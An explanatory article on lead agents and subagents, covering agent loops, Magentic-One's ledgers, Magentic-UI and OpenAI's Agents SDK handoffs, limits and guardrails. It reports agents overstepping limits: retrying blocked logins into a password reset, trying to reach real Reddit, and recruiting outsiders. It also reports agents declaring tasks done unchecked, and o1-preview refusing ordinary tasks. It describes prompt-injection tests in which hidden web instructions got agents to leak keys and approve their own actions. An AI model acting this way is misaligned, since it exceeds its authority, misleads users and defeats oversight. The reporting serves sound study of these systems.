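# Lead agents and subagents in research and coding products

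## Lead agents, subagents and the four decisions a design must settle

A large language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, such as a web search or a command line, so that it can act, read the result and choose its next step. Since late 2024, companies have released research and programming assistants in which one agent directs others. The lead agent receives the user's request, divides it among subagents and writes the final answer. Each subagent works on one part and reports back. Vendors also call the lead agent an orchestrator, a manager or a main agent. The arrangement is now common. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and found that nine could start subagents, one of them only through an add-on.

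### The agent loop, tokens and the context window

In the worked example in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user tells a coding agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model first makes a tool call to run the tests, which means that it writes out the name of a tool and its inputs, and ordinary software carries out the call. The software returns the output, which shows three failures, and calls the model again. The model uses further tool calls to read two files, then to edit one of them and rerun the tests, which pass. Its last response is only a sentence reporting that the bug is fixed. The software ends the loop because that response contains no tool call, and does not check whether the sentence is true. Each pass of the loop is a turn, so this job took four.

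The closing message can also be a question. Either way, control then returns to the user (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

Models read and write text in tokens, usually a short word or part of a longer one, and vendors charge by the token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The context window is the most text a model can take into account in one call. For GPT-6 Astra, it is 1,050,000 tokens. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, that text includes the developer's standing instructions, every message so far, every tool result, the tool descriptions and the output the model is currently writing.

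A model keeps no memory between calls, so the software resends the whole history on every turn, which makes long runs expensive. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the prompt on turn 100 is 200,000 tokens long, and the agent has sent 10.1 million tokens over the whole run. At OpenAI's price, that is $101 of input for one task. Vendors reduce this by caching, or reusing the computation for the part of a prompt that has not changed since the last call. OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens for the reused part and $12.50 per million for newly stored text, so the same run costs about $12 before output. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports real sessions of a similar size, with the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next averaging 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a set of software repair tasks.

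### Why one agent struggles with a long task

Much of what fills the context window on a long job is waste, such as fruitless searches, test logs and error messages. When the window is nearly full, the software compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. This is a problem because users usually state their requirements early.

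Agents can become less reliable well before the context window is full. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 then-current models and found that they grew less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how newer agents fail, using four large open models and questions that take many searches to answer. With one of the models, GLM-4.7, on the BrowseComp test, 58.2% of runs ended with the agent either giving up or offering a wrong answer that it had marked as uncertain in its reasoning. These endings came long before the window was full, and they became more frequent as failed searches accumulated in it. Prompting the agent to keep going lowered the figure only to 57.8%. The study left out closed models, whose vendors hide the reasoning, so it is weaker evidence about the strongest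 agents now on sale.

A rival diagnosis is that the number of steps matters more than the amount of text. If every step succeeds with probability *r* and depends on the one before, a task of *H* steps succeeds with probability *r* to the power *H*. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had agents follow a hidden chain in which each link revealed the next. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with four links and 27% of the time with sixteen. On other tasks, such as keeping several account balances up to date, shortening the history made the decline steeper. These were synthetic puzzles and mostly older or smaller models, so the rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

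The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Clearing the context should help when it removes text the agent no longer needs, such as a failed search, and hurt when it removes text that later steps depend on, such as the running balance of an account. By the same reasoning, splitting a task among several agents shortens the chain of steps only where the parts are independent.

A single agent is also slow, because it usually has to read one result before choosing the next search. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which argues for giving subagents separate context windows, describes a test that asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. A single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answers. A lead agent with subagents found them.

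### A comparison of three suppliers

A bakery owner asks an agent to compare three suppliers of cake boxes on price, delivery time and minimum order. The lead agent writes three delegation messages, which tell subagents what to do. One might read: "Find what Supplier A charges for 5,000 printed cake boxes, how long it takes to deliver to Leeds, and its smallest order. Start with the firm's own website. Do not research other suppliers. Reply in under 200 words, with a link for each figure." This message includes an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries, as Anthropic recommends.

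Each subagent starts with a fresh conversation and runs its own loop. If three subagents each read 40,000 tokens of web pages and send back a 300-token summary, the lead agent's context grows by 900 tokens, rather than the 120,000 it would have grown by if the lead agent had read the pages itself. The owner still pays for all the reading, plus three sets of instructions. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide for users of its coding agent, states that these runs use more tokens than comparable runs by one agent. In return, the owner saves time because the three searches can run at once, and the lead agent's context doesn't fill up with web pages.

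Summaries keep the lead agent's context tidy, but the lead agent knows only what they contain. If one subagent reports a price without sales tax and the other two include it, the comparison will be wrong, and the lead agent can't tell from the three numbers alone. It can send another message to check, but only if it has reason to suspect a problem. Tasks that involve writing carry an additional risk, because two subagents that edit the same code at the same time can make conflicting changes, so OpenAI suggests starting with work that is mostly reading.

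In this example, the lead agent uses the subagents as tools. It calls them, receives their results and keeps control of the reply. A handoff instead transfers the conversation to another agent, which answers the user.

### Four decisions

Even this small job requires the design to settle four questions: who divides the work, what limits spending, what ends the run, and who makes the final decision.

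Here the lead agent chose to divide the work by supplier. It could have divided it by criterion instead, and a single subagent collecting all the prices would have been more likely to notice the tax problem. The user could also have specified the division in the request, or a developer (the person or firm that configures the agents beforehand) could have set it in code.

Spending limits can apply to money, tokens, turns, tool calls or the number of subagents. Two common limits are easy to misread. A concurrency limit caps how many subagents may run at the same time, so under a limit of three, the lead agent can start a fourth as soon as one finishes. This limits the rate of spending but not the total. A depth limit caps the layers of subagents below the lead agent. If each of the three subagents could start three of its own, the bakery owner would be paying for twelve.

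A subagent normally finishes when it replies without a tool call, and the whole run finishes when the lead agent does the same. Most of the coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined use this as their main stopping condition. Some also set a limit, such as 100 turns in one and 90 loop iterations in another, but at least two ship with no turn limit.

The last word covers both the content of the answer and authority over actions. The lead agent writes the answer and may ignore what a subagent reported. If the bakery's agent could also place the order, the owner might first have to approve the purchase through a permission prompt. But if a developer has approved such actions in advance, the owner never sees a prompt.

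Who makes these four decisions depends on the kind of software. A framework is a library for building agents, and it leaves most of the choices to the developers who use it. In a finished product, the vendor has already made the choices, though users can change some settings. A framework's features therefore don't show what products do. Barbaste and colleagues examined roughly four million lines of code and found no coding agent whose running loop used a general-purpose agent framework; each team had written its own loop. But the distinction between frameworks and products is becoming less clear. Anthropic, for example, offers the loop from its coding product, Claude Code, as a kit for other developers.

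### Enforced limits and prompted limits

A developer using Anthropic's kit can cap the number of turns or the dollars spent, but neither cap is on by default. The dollar cap includes what subagents spend. Once the total reaches that cap, the software blocks new subagents and halts any still working in the background, and the model cannot override this.

An enforced limit is dependable, but it applies regardless of how the work is going. In the test-fixing example, a cap of two turns would have stopped the agent after it had read the files and before it changed anything. The user would have paid for two turns and received an error message. Some designs are gentler. For example, one of the agents in the study by Barbaste and colleagues gets a final call after its budget runs out to summarise what it has done.

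The alternative is to put the limit in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. Anthropic reports that early versions of its research agent started 50 subagents for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Its engineers then wrote guidelines into the prompts, such as using one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding. That helped, but a guideline in a prompt cannot stop the model from making more calls. The model also has to judge whether a question is simple before it can apply the rule, and the early agents were bad at judging how much effort a question needed. Developers also seem to be finding prompts inadequate for this purpose. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions from April and July 2026 and found that rules about agents' behaviour were moving from prompt text into configuration settings.

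Neither kind of limit is clearly better, and an experiment by Xia and colleagues shows how each can fail. Left to its own judgement, GLM-4.7 often stopped too early, and 58.2% of its BrowseComp runs ended in giving up or in an uncertain wrong answer. When it could pass searches to subagents, that share fell to 3.8%. Accuracy rose much less, from 33.8% to 44.0%, mainly because 42.6% of runs now reached the software's limit on turns or context and ended with no answer.

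### Bounded subtasks and open-ended objectives

If an agent is asked to "list the board members of these ten firms", some of the names may be wrong, but anyone can see whether a firm is missing. It is harder to tell when "keep improving this program" is finished, because there is always another function to speed up or another comment to rewrite. Anthropic says that developers can let the loop run until the model stops by itself on well-defined tasks, but that they should set a budget for prompts like "improve this codebase", which can keep the loop running for a long time. Work on an open-ended objective stops only when it reaches a spending limit, the user ends it, or the model judges that more work is not worthwhile.

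The bakery's request is bounded only because the owner named three suppliers and three criteria. If the owner had asked for "a better supplier", someone would have to decide how many firms to look at and what counts as better, even if the work were delegated. The lead agent could still divide the job into pieces, and each subagent could complete its piece well, but no subagent would be asked whether three suppliers were enough. That decision would stay with the lead agent, which might ask the owner or might wrongly assume the job was done once all three reports were complete.

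## Magentic-One and its ledgers, from November 2024

Magentic-One is an open-source system that Microsoft Research released in November 2024. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, plans a task and passes the parts to four fixed subagents. At every step, the Orchestrator answers a set of written questions, including whether the request is satisfied and whether the team is still making progress. By contrast, most of the coding agents described above finish when the model replies without a tool call. The paper *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) explains the design and reports the system's scores on three benchmarks.

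### Four subagents, divided by tool

The WebSurfer operates a web browser, the FileSurfer opens local files in a read-only viewer, the Coder writes programs, and the ComputerTerminal runs them. The ComputerTerminal contains no language model, so strictly speaking it is a tool rather than an agent.

In the 2024 version, the WebSurfer carries out one action per request, such as a click or a search, and returns a screenshot with a written description of the page. Fourney and colleagues compare this to telephone technical support, where the person who knows what to do cannot touch the machine. The WebSurfer can also answer a question about a whole document, so the Orchestrator doesn't have to keep telling it to scroll down.

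Because Magentic-One divides the work by tool, the Orchestrator only has to pick one of four subagents, which then picks from its own small set of actions. Other multi-agent systems of the time divided it by the roles of a human team, such as researcher, data analyst and critic. The Magentic-One paper objects that a researcher and an analyst may both need a browser, so a developer has to build the same ability twice. Microsoft did not test the two arrangements against each other.

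A fixed team has drawbacks. The Orchestrator calls one subagent at a time, so dividing the work doesn't save time the way the bakery owner's three simultaneous searches did. Subagents that the task doesn't need still add to the Orchestrator's list of options, and a skill that no subagent has is unavailable. Anthropic's Research system, which followed in April 2025, creates its subagents on demand instead.

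### The task ledger and the progress ledger

The Orchestrator works in two nested loops. The outer loop writes the task ledger, a working document that holds facts, guesses and a plan. When a request arrives, the Orchestrator makes four lists: facts that the user gave or that it has verified, facts to look up, facts to work out by reasoning or code, and educated guesses. The last list is for details that the model recalls imperfectly from its training. The Orchestrator labels these as guesses so that the other agents don't rely on them unless the team gets stuck or runs out of time.

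The Orchestrator then reads the descriptions of its subagents and writes a plan in ordinary language that assigns each step to a subagent. The plan is a hint, and neither the Orchestrator nor the subagents have to follow it exactly.

The inner loop does the work. On each pass, or round, the Orchestrator fills in the progress ledger by answering five questions:

- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team repeating itself?
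- Is it making progress?
- Which subagent should act next?
- What instruction should that subagent get?

If the request is not yet satisfied, the software normally sends the instruction to the chosen subagent, and the Orchestrator reads the reply before the next round.

A stall counter tracks the answers to the questions about repetition and progress, going up by one each time the Orchestrator reports a loop or a lack of progress. In Microsoft's experiments, the inner loop ended once the count passed 2. The Orchestrator then had to write down what had probably gone wrong, what it had learned and what it might do differently. It then revised the task ledger and the plan, and the software cleared every agent's context before the inner loop started again.

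Clearing the contexts may help, since Xia and colleagues later found that agents gave up more often as failed searches accumulated in their contexts. But it also discards useful work. After a new plan, a subagent has only the information in the ledger and its next instruction.

The run ends when the Orchestrator judges the request satisfied or when the team reaches a limit the developer set, such as a maximum number of attempts or total time. The Orchestrator then reviews the transcript and the ledger and gives either a final answer or its best guess. Guessing suits a test, where a wrong answer usually scores no worse than a blank, but a user would need to know that the answer was a guess.

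The stall counter combines the enforced and prompted limits described earlier. The software enforces the threshold, but it counts stalls based on the model's own progress reports. If the Orchestrator reports progress after every useless search, the counter never rises, and only the limit on time or attempts will end the run.

### One task through both loops

Fourney and colleagues illustrate the design with a task from the GAIA benchmark. The user supplies an image of a Python script and a list of strings. Running the script on the strings produces the address of a web page that contains a second program, written in C++. The team has to run the second program and return the sum of the third and fifth integers.

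In the illustrated run, nothing goes wrong. The FileSurfer reads the script from the image, the Coder analyses it, and the ComputerTerminal runs it and gets the address. The WebSurfer opens the page and copies out the C++ code, which the Coder analyses and the ComputerTerminal runs. After these six steps, the Orchestrator judges the task complete and gives the result.

Suppose instead that the FileSurfer mistakes a lowercase "l" in the image for the digit 1. The script still runs, but it prints an address that doesn't exist. The WebSurfer reports a missing page, and the stall counter goes to 1. The Orchestrator tells it to reload the page, which fails, and the counter goes to 2. A web search for the address finds nothing, so the counter goes to 3 and the inner loop ends.

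The Orchestrator writes that the address is probably wrong, which casts doubt on the script that produced it. It moves the text of the script from the verified facts to the guesses and writes a new plan, which begins with checking the image again for characters that look alike. The software clears the contexts. This time the FileSurfer reads the letter correctly, the address works, and the remaining steps go as before.

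The replan worked only because the Orchestrator identified the right step as the likely source of the error. If it had attributed the failure to the website being down, it might have sent the WebSurfer to look for an archived copy of a page that never existed. If the misreading had changed a number in the calculation instead of a letter in the address, every step might have appeared to succeed. The work would not have stalled, and the Orchestrator would have marked the request as satisfied with a wrong sum.

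### The 2024 evaluation

Microsoft tested the same team on three benchmarks between August and October 2024. GAIA has 465 questions for general assistants, each with one correct answer. AssistantBench has 214 questions that take a person several minutes of browsing, such as which supermarkets near a Chicago park sell a ready-made salad for under $15. WebArena has 812 tasks on working imitations of a shop, a forum and other sites. Each run began in a fresh, isolated environment, so a program installed or a file deleted in one task could not affect the next.

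One version of the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout. The other used o1-preview, an early reasoning model, for the Coder and the Orchestrator's outer loop. The table gives the best version's score on each benchmark, in percent.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | Magentic-One | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA (test questions) | 6.7 | 38.0 | 92.0 |
| AssistantBench (test questions, partial credit) | 16.5 | 27.7 | not reported |
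| WebArena (all tasks) | 14.9 | 32.8 | 78.2 |

The WebArena figure is for GPT-4o only, because o1-preview refused 26% of the tasks on one site and 12% on another. For example, it refused to create a group and add members to it.

On GAIA and AssistantBench, these scores were statistically level with the best entries on the leaderboards of October 2024. On WebArena, two systems did clearly better, one of them scoring 57.1%. WebArena has no hidden test questions, so Microsoft split the tasks itself. Magentic-One solved 35.1% of the tasks the researchers had used while debugging and 30.5% of the rest, which suggests some overfitting. Rival entries may have had the same problem.

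Fourney and colleagues suggest that the planning overhead is worthwhile on long tasks but a hindrance on short ones. Their figures only partly support this. On AssistantBench, Magentic-One with o1-preview trailed the best rival on easy questions and slightly beat it on hard ones. On GAIA, however, it led only at the easiest level.

Most tasks took dozens of model calls, perhaps several dollars and tens of minutes. Cost was not part of the formal evaluation.

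To find out what the ledgers contributed, the researchers replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent acted next. The agents then solved 31% fewer of GAIA's public validation questions. This change removed the ledgers, the plan, the loop detection and the explicit instructions together, so the result can't show which of them mattered.

Removing a single subagent reduced performance by between 21% (the Coder and ComputerTerminal) and 39% (the FileSurfer). The remaining agents sometimes compensated. For example, when the agents could not run code, the FileSurfer read a program and predicted its output. But removing the FileSurfer also removes the ability to open files, so these drops are weak evidence of whether five components work better than one agent with all the same tools. Microsoft did not make that comparison and left the question to future research.

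For the error analysis, GPT-4o used the logs to summarize what went wrong in each task, then sorted the summaries into categories. The most common problem was that agents repeated an unproductive action, such as running a failed search again with the same words. The second most common was that the team marked tasks complete without checking the result. The progress ledger includes questions about both repetition and completion, but the model evidently often answered them wrongly. The categories are rough, because GPT-4o was grading a system built on GPT-4o and one of its "error" categories was successful task completion.

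The 2024 scores are long out of date as a measure of what agents can do. The top entry on GAIA's official leaderboard, dated June 2026, scored 93.36% on the same test questions, above the human figure. The organisers have closed the leaderboard for the public validation questions because they no longer consider it informative. Steel, a company that tracks agent benchmarks, listed a best WebArena score of 74.3% in July 2026.

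Much of the GAIA improvement comes from better models. In *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026), one agent design scored 61.8% on the validation questions with GPT-4o and 81.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Leading entries also tend to combine models from several companies, and some teams make repeated attempts. *Lemon Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a lead agent limited to 10 rounds and subagents limited to 20, but the system got three tries at each task in the evaluation. A modern leaderboard score therefore doesn't show whether the ledgers were a good idea.

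### What blocked agents did

During development, a configuration mistake stopped the agents from logging in to one of the WebArena sites. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset its password. In other runs, the agents noticed that WebArena's imitation forum was not Reddit and tried to go to the real one, but network restrictions blocked them. They also accepted cookie notices and terms of service without asking anyone, but refused to solve captchas, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out.

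Fourney and colleagues were more worried by a handful of other cases, in which agents that got stuck tried to recruit people to help. The agents tried to post on social media and to email a textbook's authors, and in one case they drafted a freedom of information request to a government body. None of these attempts succeeded, either because the agents lacked the accounts and tools or because a person watching stopped them.

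Asking for help when stuck is reasonable, but the team had no member representing the user, and the loops had no step for asking the user a question. An Orchestrator told to try something different after a stall could therefore only look for help elsewhere. The paper recommends giving agents as few privileges as possible and supervising them closely. It also says agents should learn which actions are hard to undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email, and check with a person before taking them.

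Microsoft has since added some of this as optional features in AutoGen, the library it built Magentic-One on. A developer can add the user to the team, or supply a function that approves code before it runs. According to Microsoft's source code, the code runs without approval if the developer doesn't supply that function.

### Magentic-UI gives the user a part

In May 2025 Microsoft released *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a research prototype that adapts the Orchestrator and its team. It adds the user to the team as another agent to whom the Orchestrator can assign a step.

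The Orchestrator asks a question if the request is unclear, then shows the user its plan as a list of steps. The user can edit the plan directly or change it by sending a message, and no work starts until the user accepts it. The team must follow the plan more strictly than in Magentic-One, because the software tracks the current step and moves on only when the Orchestrator judges that step complete. The user must also approve any new plan made after a failure.

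Magentic-UI checks actions separately even after the user has accepted the plan, because the subagents often do more within a step than its description mentions. Its developers marked each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, scrolling never does, and a language model decides whether to ask before clicking a button, since a click might be harmless or might place an order. The user can also pause the run at any time and take over the browser. The Orchestrator is instructed to ask the user for help only after the other agents have done their best.

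Mozannar and colleagues measured what the user adds by testing the agents on 162 GAIA validation questions, with and without a language model playing the user. The agents ran on GPT-4o and solved 30.3% of the questions alone. They solved 42.6% when the simulated user was o4-mini, a stronger model, and 51.9% when it was GPT-4o with a human-written solution plan for each question. With those plans available, the agents asked the user for help in only 10% of the tasks.

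The last result is less impressive than it looks. In 18% of the tasks, the agents produced no answer and the simulated user gave one instead. The solution plans often contained the correct answer, so up to 18 points of the 21.6-point gain could have come from a user who already had it, rather than from better plans or timely advice. Real users don't usually have a worked solution, although the researchers argue, perhaps rightly, that they would help more because they can step in without waiting for a question.

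In a study of how users behave, 12 people each took part in an hour-long session and ran three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and working out whether an annual aquarium pass would save a family money. Seven edited plans to add their own preferences, and three complained that the agents hadn't taken up their changes. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, though participants did want to approve payments. Only five of the 12 agreed that they would like to use the system often.

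Participants had the final say but did not always use it carefully. One noticed that the agents were taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site but decided to trust the result anyway. Another saw that the list had five recipes instead of six and called it good enough. These were test tasks with little at stake, so people might check more closely when spending their own money. The study did not measure whether the system saved anyone time.

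The prototype also gives some evidence about when agents stop. On WebGames, a set of browser puzzles that reveal a password when solved, the agents replanned in 52.9% of the tasks, about the same share as they failed. The password was a clear sign of success, and the agents kept going until they got it. GAIA gives no such sign, so the Orchestrator has to decide when an answer is good enough.

In a separate safety test, Microsoft tried 24 attacks, such as fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. None worked against the default settings. With the protections switched off, hidden instructions got the agents to send out private login keys, search a user's email for security codes, and log in to Magentic-UI's own web page and approve their own actions. The default setup runs the agents in isolated containers so that they can't reach the approval button.

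A successor, MagenticLite, followed in May 2026 and runs on smaller models. Microsoft Research says the system still pauses for approval before logins and irreversible submissions.

### Magentic orchestration in Agent Framework

Microsoft also included the design as a ready-made pattern in Agent Framework, its library for building multi-agent software. The developer supplies a manager, which takes the Orchestrator's role, and any subagents they like. By default, the manager uses the prompts from the original paper. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), a July announcement, says that developers choose the participants and the limits, and the manager decides everything between the goal and the answer.

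Three limits cap the total number of rounds, the number of rounds without progress before a replan, and the number of times the manager may reset the plan. In December 2025, Microsoft listed the defaults as 10, 3 and 2, and its 2026 examples use the same numbers.

These caps interact. In the example with the misread script, the first three rounds produce the wrong address. With a stall limit of 3, it takes four failed attempts to find the page to trigger a replan, which brings the count to seven rounds. Rereading the image, checking the script and running it again takes three more. The run would then have the right address but hit the cap of 10 before opening the page. To give the second plan a real chance, a developer needs to set the round cap higher than the number of rounds the task would take if all went well.

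None of the three limits is a budget for tokens or money. In the original Magentic-One, a round with the WebSurfer meant a single browser action, so the number of rounds roughly measured the work done. But a developer's own subagent might make one search or thirty in a round, and either would count as one round.

Developers can now set whether a person reviews the plan. When review is on, the run pauses until the user approves the plan or sends comments, which the manager uses to write a new one. The run also pauses for review after a stall, and the request then includes the progress ledger so the user can see why the old plan failed. The December 2025 version also let the user edit the plan's text directly. According to Microsoft's documentation from June 2026, review is off by default in Python and on by default in Microsoft's .NET platform, so whether a user sees the plan can depend on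 the developer's choice of language. Coding products also have permission prompts for individual actions, and approving a plan does not replace them.

The July announcement calls the pattern stable, which refers to the software, not to how well the teams perform. The June documentation warns that nobody has tested the pattern with teams that differ from the original, but its own example uses such a team. It has two subagents, a researcher and a coder, and the researcher is told not to do quantitative analysis. This is closer to the division by job title that the 2024 paper argued against.

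## Handoffs in the OpenAI Agents SDK, from March 2025

In October 2024, a month before Magentic-One appeared, OpenAI released Swarm, a small experimental library for passing a conversation from one agent to another. The tutorial behind it, OpenAI's *Orchestrating Agents*, starts with a single customer service agent that has instructions and a few tools. Such an agent may struggle as the developer gives it more kinds of jobs. With Swarm, the developer writes separate instructions and tools for each job, treats each set as an agent, and lets the model switch between them. OpenAI meant the library only as an example and told developers not to use it directly in production.

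The Agents SDK (software development kit) replaced Swarm in March 2025. According to OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025), it kept handoffs and added automatic checks, called guardrails, and a way to view what each agent did during a run. OpenAI still maintains the SDK and released version 0.26.0 for Python on 24 November 2026. The SDK is a framework that runs inside the developer's application, and the developer supplies the tools and decides who approves what. OpenAI also offers a hosted service that runs the loop from Codex, its coding agent.

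### How a handoff works

The SDK presents each handoff to the model as another tool. For example, suppose a shop's triage agent routes customers' messages, and the developer lists a refund agent as one of its handoffs. The triage agent's model then gets a tool named `transfer_to_refund_agent`, according to OpenAI's *Handoffs*. The developer can add a short description of when to use the tool, or hide it in some situations, such as before a customer has logged in.

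An ordinary tool, such as an order lookup, returns text to the agent that called it, while a transfer tool changes which agent is active. The software replaces the triage agent's instructions and tools with the refund agent's, keeps the conversation so far, and restarts the loop by calling the model. Swarm's version also sent the model an instruction to adopt its new persona immediately.

By default, the refund agent sees the whole conversation, including earlier tool calls. OpenAI compares this to a phone call in which the person you are transferred to already knows everything you said. The customer doesn't have to repeat anything, but the shop pays for the refund agent to read text it may not need. A developer can add a filter that edits the history first, and the SDK includes one that removes all tool calls.

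In version 0.6.0 of the Python SDK, handoffs collapsed the earlier conversation into a single message by default before passing it on. OpenAI wrote that it had evaluated the change and thought it worked better, but made it optional, and off by default, in version 0.7.0.

The triage agent can also attach a note to the transfer, such as a reason and a priority. The note goes to the developer's code, which might log it. The refund agent's main input is still the conversation.

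### A refund request

A customer of an online shoe shop writes, "You charged me twice for order 1182. Can I have one payment back?" The application starts a run with the triage agent, which calls the transfer tool on the first turn. On the second turn, the refund agent looks up the order and finds two payments of $60. On the third it calls the refund tool for one of them, and on the fourth it tells the customer that $60 is on its way. That reply contains no tool call, so the run ends. The triage agent doesn't see the reply before it reaches the customer.

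The customer then asks how long the refund will take. Each new message starts a new run, and the developer's code chooses which agent starts it. The SDK records which agent was active last, and OpenAI's *Quickstart* advises developers to start the next run with that agent if the specialist should stay in control. Swarm's demonstration program always started with the last active agent. If the shop's application instead starts every run with the triage agent, that agent must answer the question or transfer the customer again.

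Staying with the refund agent works until the customer changes the subject. The refund agent has no sales tools, so it can't help if the next message is about buying boots, and it can't send the customer back unless the developer gave it a handoff to do so. In Swarm's example, both specialists had a tool for returning to triage when a topic fell outside their work. Only the triage agent could call in a human, so a customer who asked the refund agent for a person had to go back through triage first.

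### Peers without a lead agent

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes agents as peers "on equal footing" when they use handoffs. The triage agent receives the request, but it isn't a lead agent in the sense used so far, because it doesn't assemble or check the answer. Magentic-One's Orchestrator reads every subagent's reply before deciding what happens next, but no agent does this after a handoff.

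If the refund agent mistakenly returns both payments, a check that the developer wrote in advance might catch the error, or an employee who has to approve the refund might. Otherwise the customer would have to report it, and has little reason to.

Requests with two parts are also a problem. If a customer asks for a refund and for help finding a wider shoe, the triage agent has to choose one agent to take over the conversation. The refund agent receives the shoe question in the history, but its instructions are about refunds. The customer gets help with both only if the refund agent recognizes that the shoe question is still open and has a handoff to an agent that can answer it.

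### The agent as a tool

The SDK also lets a lead agent, which OpenAI calls the manager, use specialist agents as tools. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for "hello" in Spanish, French and Italian, and the manager calls three translation agents and combines their answers. A handoff would work poorly here because the Spanish agent would take over the conversation with two translations still to do.

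After a handoff, the specialist gets the conversation history. When a manager calls it as a tool instead, it gets only the delegation message that the manager writes as the tool's input, and its last message goes back to the manager as the tool's result.

The manager can therefore check that message before the user sees anything, but a developer can remove this check. The source code in OpenAI's *Agents* includes a setting that makes the first tool result the final output, without sending it to the manager's model.

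OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to decide first which agent should be responsible for the answer the user sees. It recommends a handoff when a specialist should take over a branch of the conversation. It recommends calling the specialist as a tool when the specialist has a bounded job, such as summarising a text, or when the manager agent should combine several results. A refund suits a handoff if the specialist has to ask the customer several questions, because the manager would have to relay each one if it called the specialist as a tool.

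### Starting with one agent

OpenAI advises avoiding both arrangements until a single agent proves inadequate. Splitting too early adds prompts to maintain, records to read and places that need approval, without necessarily improving the work. For a shop with several similar procedures, the practical guide suggests keeping one agent and one prompt, and filling in details such as the customer's name and the relevant policy.

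The guide suggests splitting an agent when its prompt has so many if-then branches that it is hard to manage, or when the agent keeps choosing the wrong tool even after the developer has improved the tools' names and descriptions. The number of tools matters less than how much they overlap. Some agents manage more than 15 distinct tools, while others struggle with fewer than 10 overlapping ones.

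This advice is plausible, and it comes from a company with some interest in selling more model calls. But OpenAI bases it on customers' experience and gives no measurements, so it's unclear how much harm a premature split does.

### The turn cap

A run can take up to 10 turns by default, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*. A handoff continues the same run, so all the agents in the chain share this limit. The refund request above used four turns, including one for the transfer. If two agents kept sending a customer back and forth, the run would end when it reached the limit.

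When a run exceeds the cap, the SDK raises an error that the developer's application has to handle, called `MaxTurnsExceeded` in Python and `MaxTurnsExceededError` in TypeScript. In Python, the developer can instead supply a function that returns a prepared message. OpenAI's example is a request to the user to narrow the request. Newer versions also let developers turn the cap off.

Reaching the cap doesn't undo anything the agents have already done. With a cap of three turns, the refund agent would return the $60 on the third turn, and the run would fail before the agent could tell the customer. A prepared message such as "I couldn't finish" would be misleading, and the customer might ask for the refund again. A developer who writes such a message needs to check first which actions went through.

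Agents called as tools don't share the manager's turn limit. In the Python source code, each call starts a separate run with its own limit, which is the default unless the developer sets another. If a manager with a limit of 10 turns called one specialist on each turn, and each specialist used 10 turns of its own, the shop would pay for 110 model calls. It could pay for even more if the manager called several specialists in one turn. The SDK adds the specialists' tokens to the manager's usage total, which helps a developer see the cost afterwards but doesn't limit it.

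If an agent runs out of turns after a handoff, the whole run fails. If a specialist called as a tool runs out of turns, the manager instead receives an error message by default and can try again or answer without the result.

### Which agents the guardrails cover

A guardrail can check a user's message, an agent's final reply or a tool call, and it can stop the run if it finds a problem. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, an agent's input guardrails run only if that agent is the first in the run, and its output guardrails run only if it produces the final output. Tool guardrails run on the tools the developer attached them to.

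In the shoe shop, a fraud check on messages to the refund agent would not run on the customer's first message, because the triage agent received it. A check on the triage agent's replies would not run either, because the refund agent wrote the reply.

If the application starts the run for the second message with the refund agent, that agent's input guardrails apply and the triage agent's do not. A shop's only fraud check, if placed on the triage agent, would therefore cover the opening message but not the later messages to the refund agent. Someone could open with a harmless question about a refund and make a fraudulent claim in the next message.

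Developers can close this gap by attaching the check to the run settings instead of to an agent, so it applies whichever agent starts. They can also put a check on the refund tool itself. A few lines of ordinary code there could block a second refund on the same order, whichever agent requested it. For managers that call specialists as tools, OpenAI recommends placing checks next to any tool with side effects.

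By default, input guardrails run at the same time as the agent, which makes the reply faster. But the agent may already have used tokens or called a tool by the time the check fails. OpenAI advises developers to run the check first when starting the agent right away would be too costly or risky.

Some guardrails are themselves language models. In one of OpenAI's examples, a second agent decides whether a user is asking for help with maths homework. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *OpenAI Agents SDK* that parts of the design looked like "trying to solve AI security problems with more AI". His objection is fair for deliberate attacks, since a message written to fool the refund agent might also fool the checking model. It doesn't apply to fixed rules in code, such as a maximum refund, and OpenAI recommends combining several kinds of check.

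### Pausing for approval

A developer can mark a tool as needing approval for every call or only for calls that meet a condition, such as refunds above $100. When the model requests a call that needs approval, the SDK pauses the run before executing it and gives the application a list of pending requests and a saved copy of the run. Once the application has approved or rejected each request, it resumes the run from that copy.

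The pause can last as long as necessary. If the refund agent asks for a large refund on Friday evening, the application can store the run and resume it when an employee looks at the request on Monday. Resuming continues the same run, so the refund agent stays active and the turn count continues from where it stopped. This also works when the tool belongs to a specialist that a manager has called.

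A developer can also require approval for the manager's call to the specialist. This gives the reviewer less control, because the specialist hasn't decided what to do yet. For example, an employee who approves a call to the refund agent hasn't seen the refund amount. To review the amount, the employee needs an approval step on the refund tool.

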